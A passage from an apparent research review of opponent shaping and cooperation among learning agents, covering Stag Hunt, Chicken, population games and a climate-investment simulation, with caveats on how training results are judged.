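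The prompt told both agents the payoffs, and the naive learner could have secured 1 per round by always defecting. Every concept in the table therefore rules out this outcome. The naive learner may have needed more training to escape, or its algorithm may have been unable to find a better policy. A perfect predictive equilibrium does allow such one-sided exploitation.

In Stag Hunt, shaping helped both players. Hunting stag together pays 4 each and hunting hare together pays 1 each, while a player who hunts stag alone gets 0 and the other gets 3. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, but every pair with a shaper settled on stag. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, but the only farsighted stable set contains just the stag outcome, since a player who switches to stag can expect the other to follow. This set correctly predicts the result for pairs with a shaper, but naive learners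 usually settled on the outcome it excludes.

Starting policies had their clearest effect in a control experiment in Chicken, where they largely determined which Nash equilibrium the agents reached. Both agents were naive, but the first also saw a count of past outcomes. It averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38. Changing the letters that stood for the opponent's actions reversed the result, to 1.00 and 3.00, even though the first agent still had the extra information. The new letters had changed how often the untrained model chose each action. With the original letters, training began with the first agent going straight while the other swerved in 40 per cent of rounds. With the new letters, the first agent swerved while the other went straight in 46 per cent.

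These experiments pair a shaper with a naive learner, or two naive learners with each other. They show that language models can shape and be shaped, but not what two shapers would do when paired with each other.

### More than two players

With more players, adding shapers can make the group worse off. *Leading the Pack* (2023) varied the number of shapers in groups that also contained naive learners:

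| Game | Effect of adding shapers |
| --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Total payoff was highest when about a third of players were shapers, and too many lowered it |
| Snowdrift, where one cooperator is enough | More shapers helped, by coordinating on which naive learner to exploit |
| Stag Hunt and tragedy of the commons | More shapers brought no gain |

The result for the prisoner's dilemma fits Meulemans and colleagues' finding that learning-aware agents need naive agents around them. None of the concepts in the table depends on the share of shapers in the population, unless we define the game to include the whole population.

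Differences in learning rate can also produce cooperation, even when no agent tries to shape the others. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), each member of a population is a selfish gradient learner that updates against the whole population at once. The agents end up defecting unconditionally if they all learn at the same rate, but if their rates vary, they settle on forms of generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. They then earn nearly the highest possible total payoff.

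Information about opponents also hindered cooperation in a population, but for a different reason than in Weis and colleagues' experiment. According to *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), when agents know who they are facing, a cooperator has to learn to protect itself from many different agents, while a defector can profit by learning to exploit just one.

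The largest shaping experiment here is in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026), which applies Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy. Companies can pay to reduce climate risk, and investors choose which companies to fund. The researchers made climate spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise the game was barely a social dilemma. Over ten runs at each size, Advantage Alignment kept total wealth high in groups of up to ten agents. Ordinary learners trained on everyone's combined payoff did worse once there were more than two companies and two investors.

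Duque and colleagues attribute part of this success to a bias early in training. An agent's estimates of its future payoffs lag behind its improving policy, so its past play seems to have gone better than expected. This leads Advantage Alignment to favour actions that benefit the other agents. The bias fades as the estimates catch up, but by then it may have kept the agents out of a bad equilibrium. All the companies shared one set of parameters and all the investors shared another, so no single company could learn to free-ride on the rest.

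### When training stops

Most of the evidence for cooperation between trained agents comes from two-player, two-action games and a handful of algorithms. Weis and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues also judge where training ends up mainly from learning curves that level off, which can mislead. In Weis and colleagues' third step, pairs of A2C extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later fell back to defection. Those runs would have looked cooperative if training had stopped earlier.

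The choice of settings may also favour cooperation. Both teams searched over settings such as the learning rate and reported results for the best-performing ones. Because cooperating agents earn more, this search tends to select settings that produce cooperation. The results show that these methods can reach cooperation, but not how often they would with settings chosen in advance.

A more direct test would be to freeze one member of a cooperative pair and train a new opponent to earn as much as possible against it. If the new opponent earned more than the original partner did, the pair was not in Nash equilibrium. Lee and colleagues trained opponents like this against their learning rule, but used them mainly to make the rule harder to exploit.
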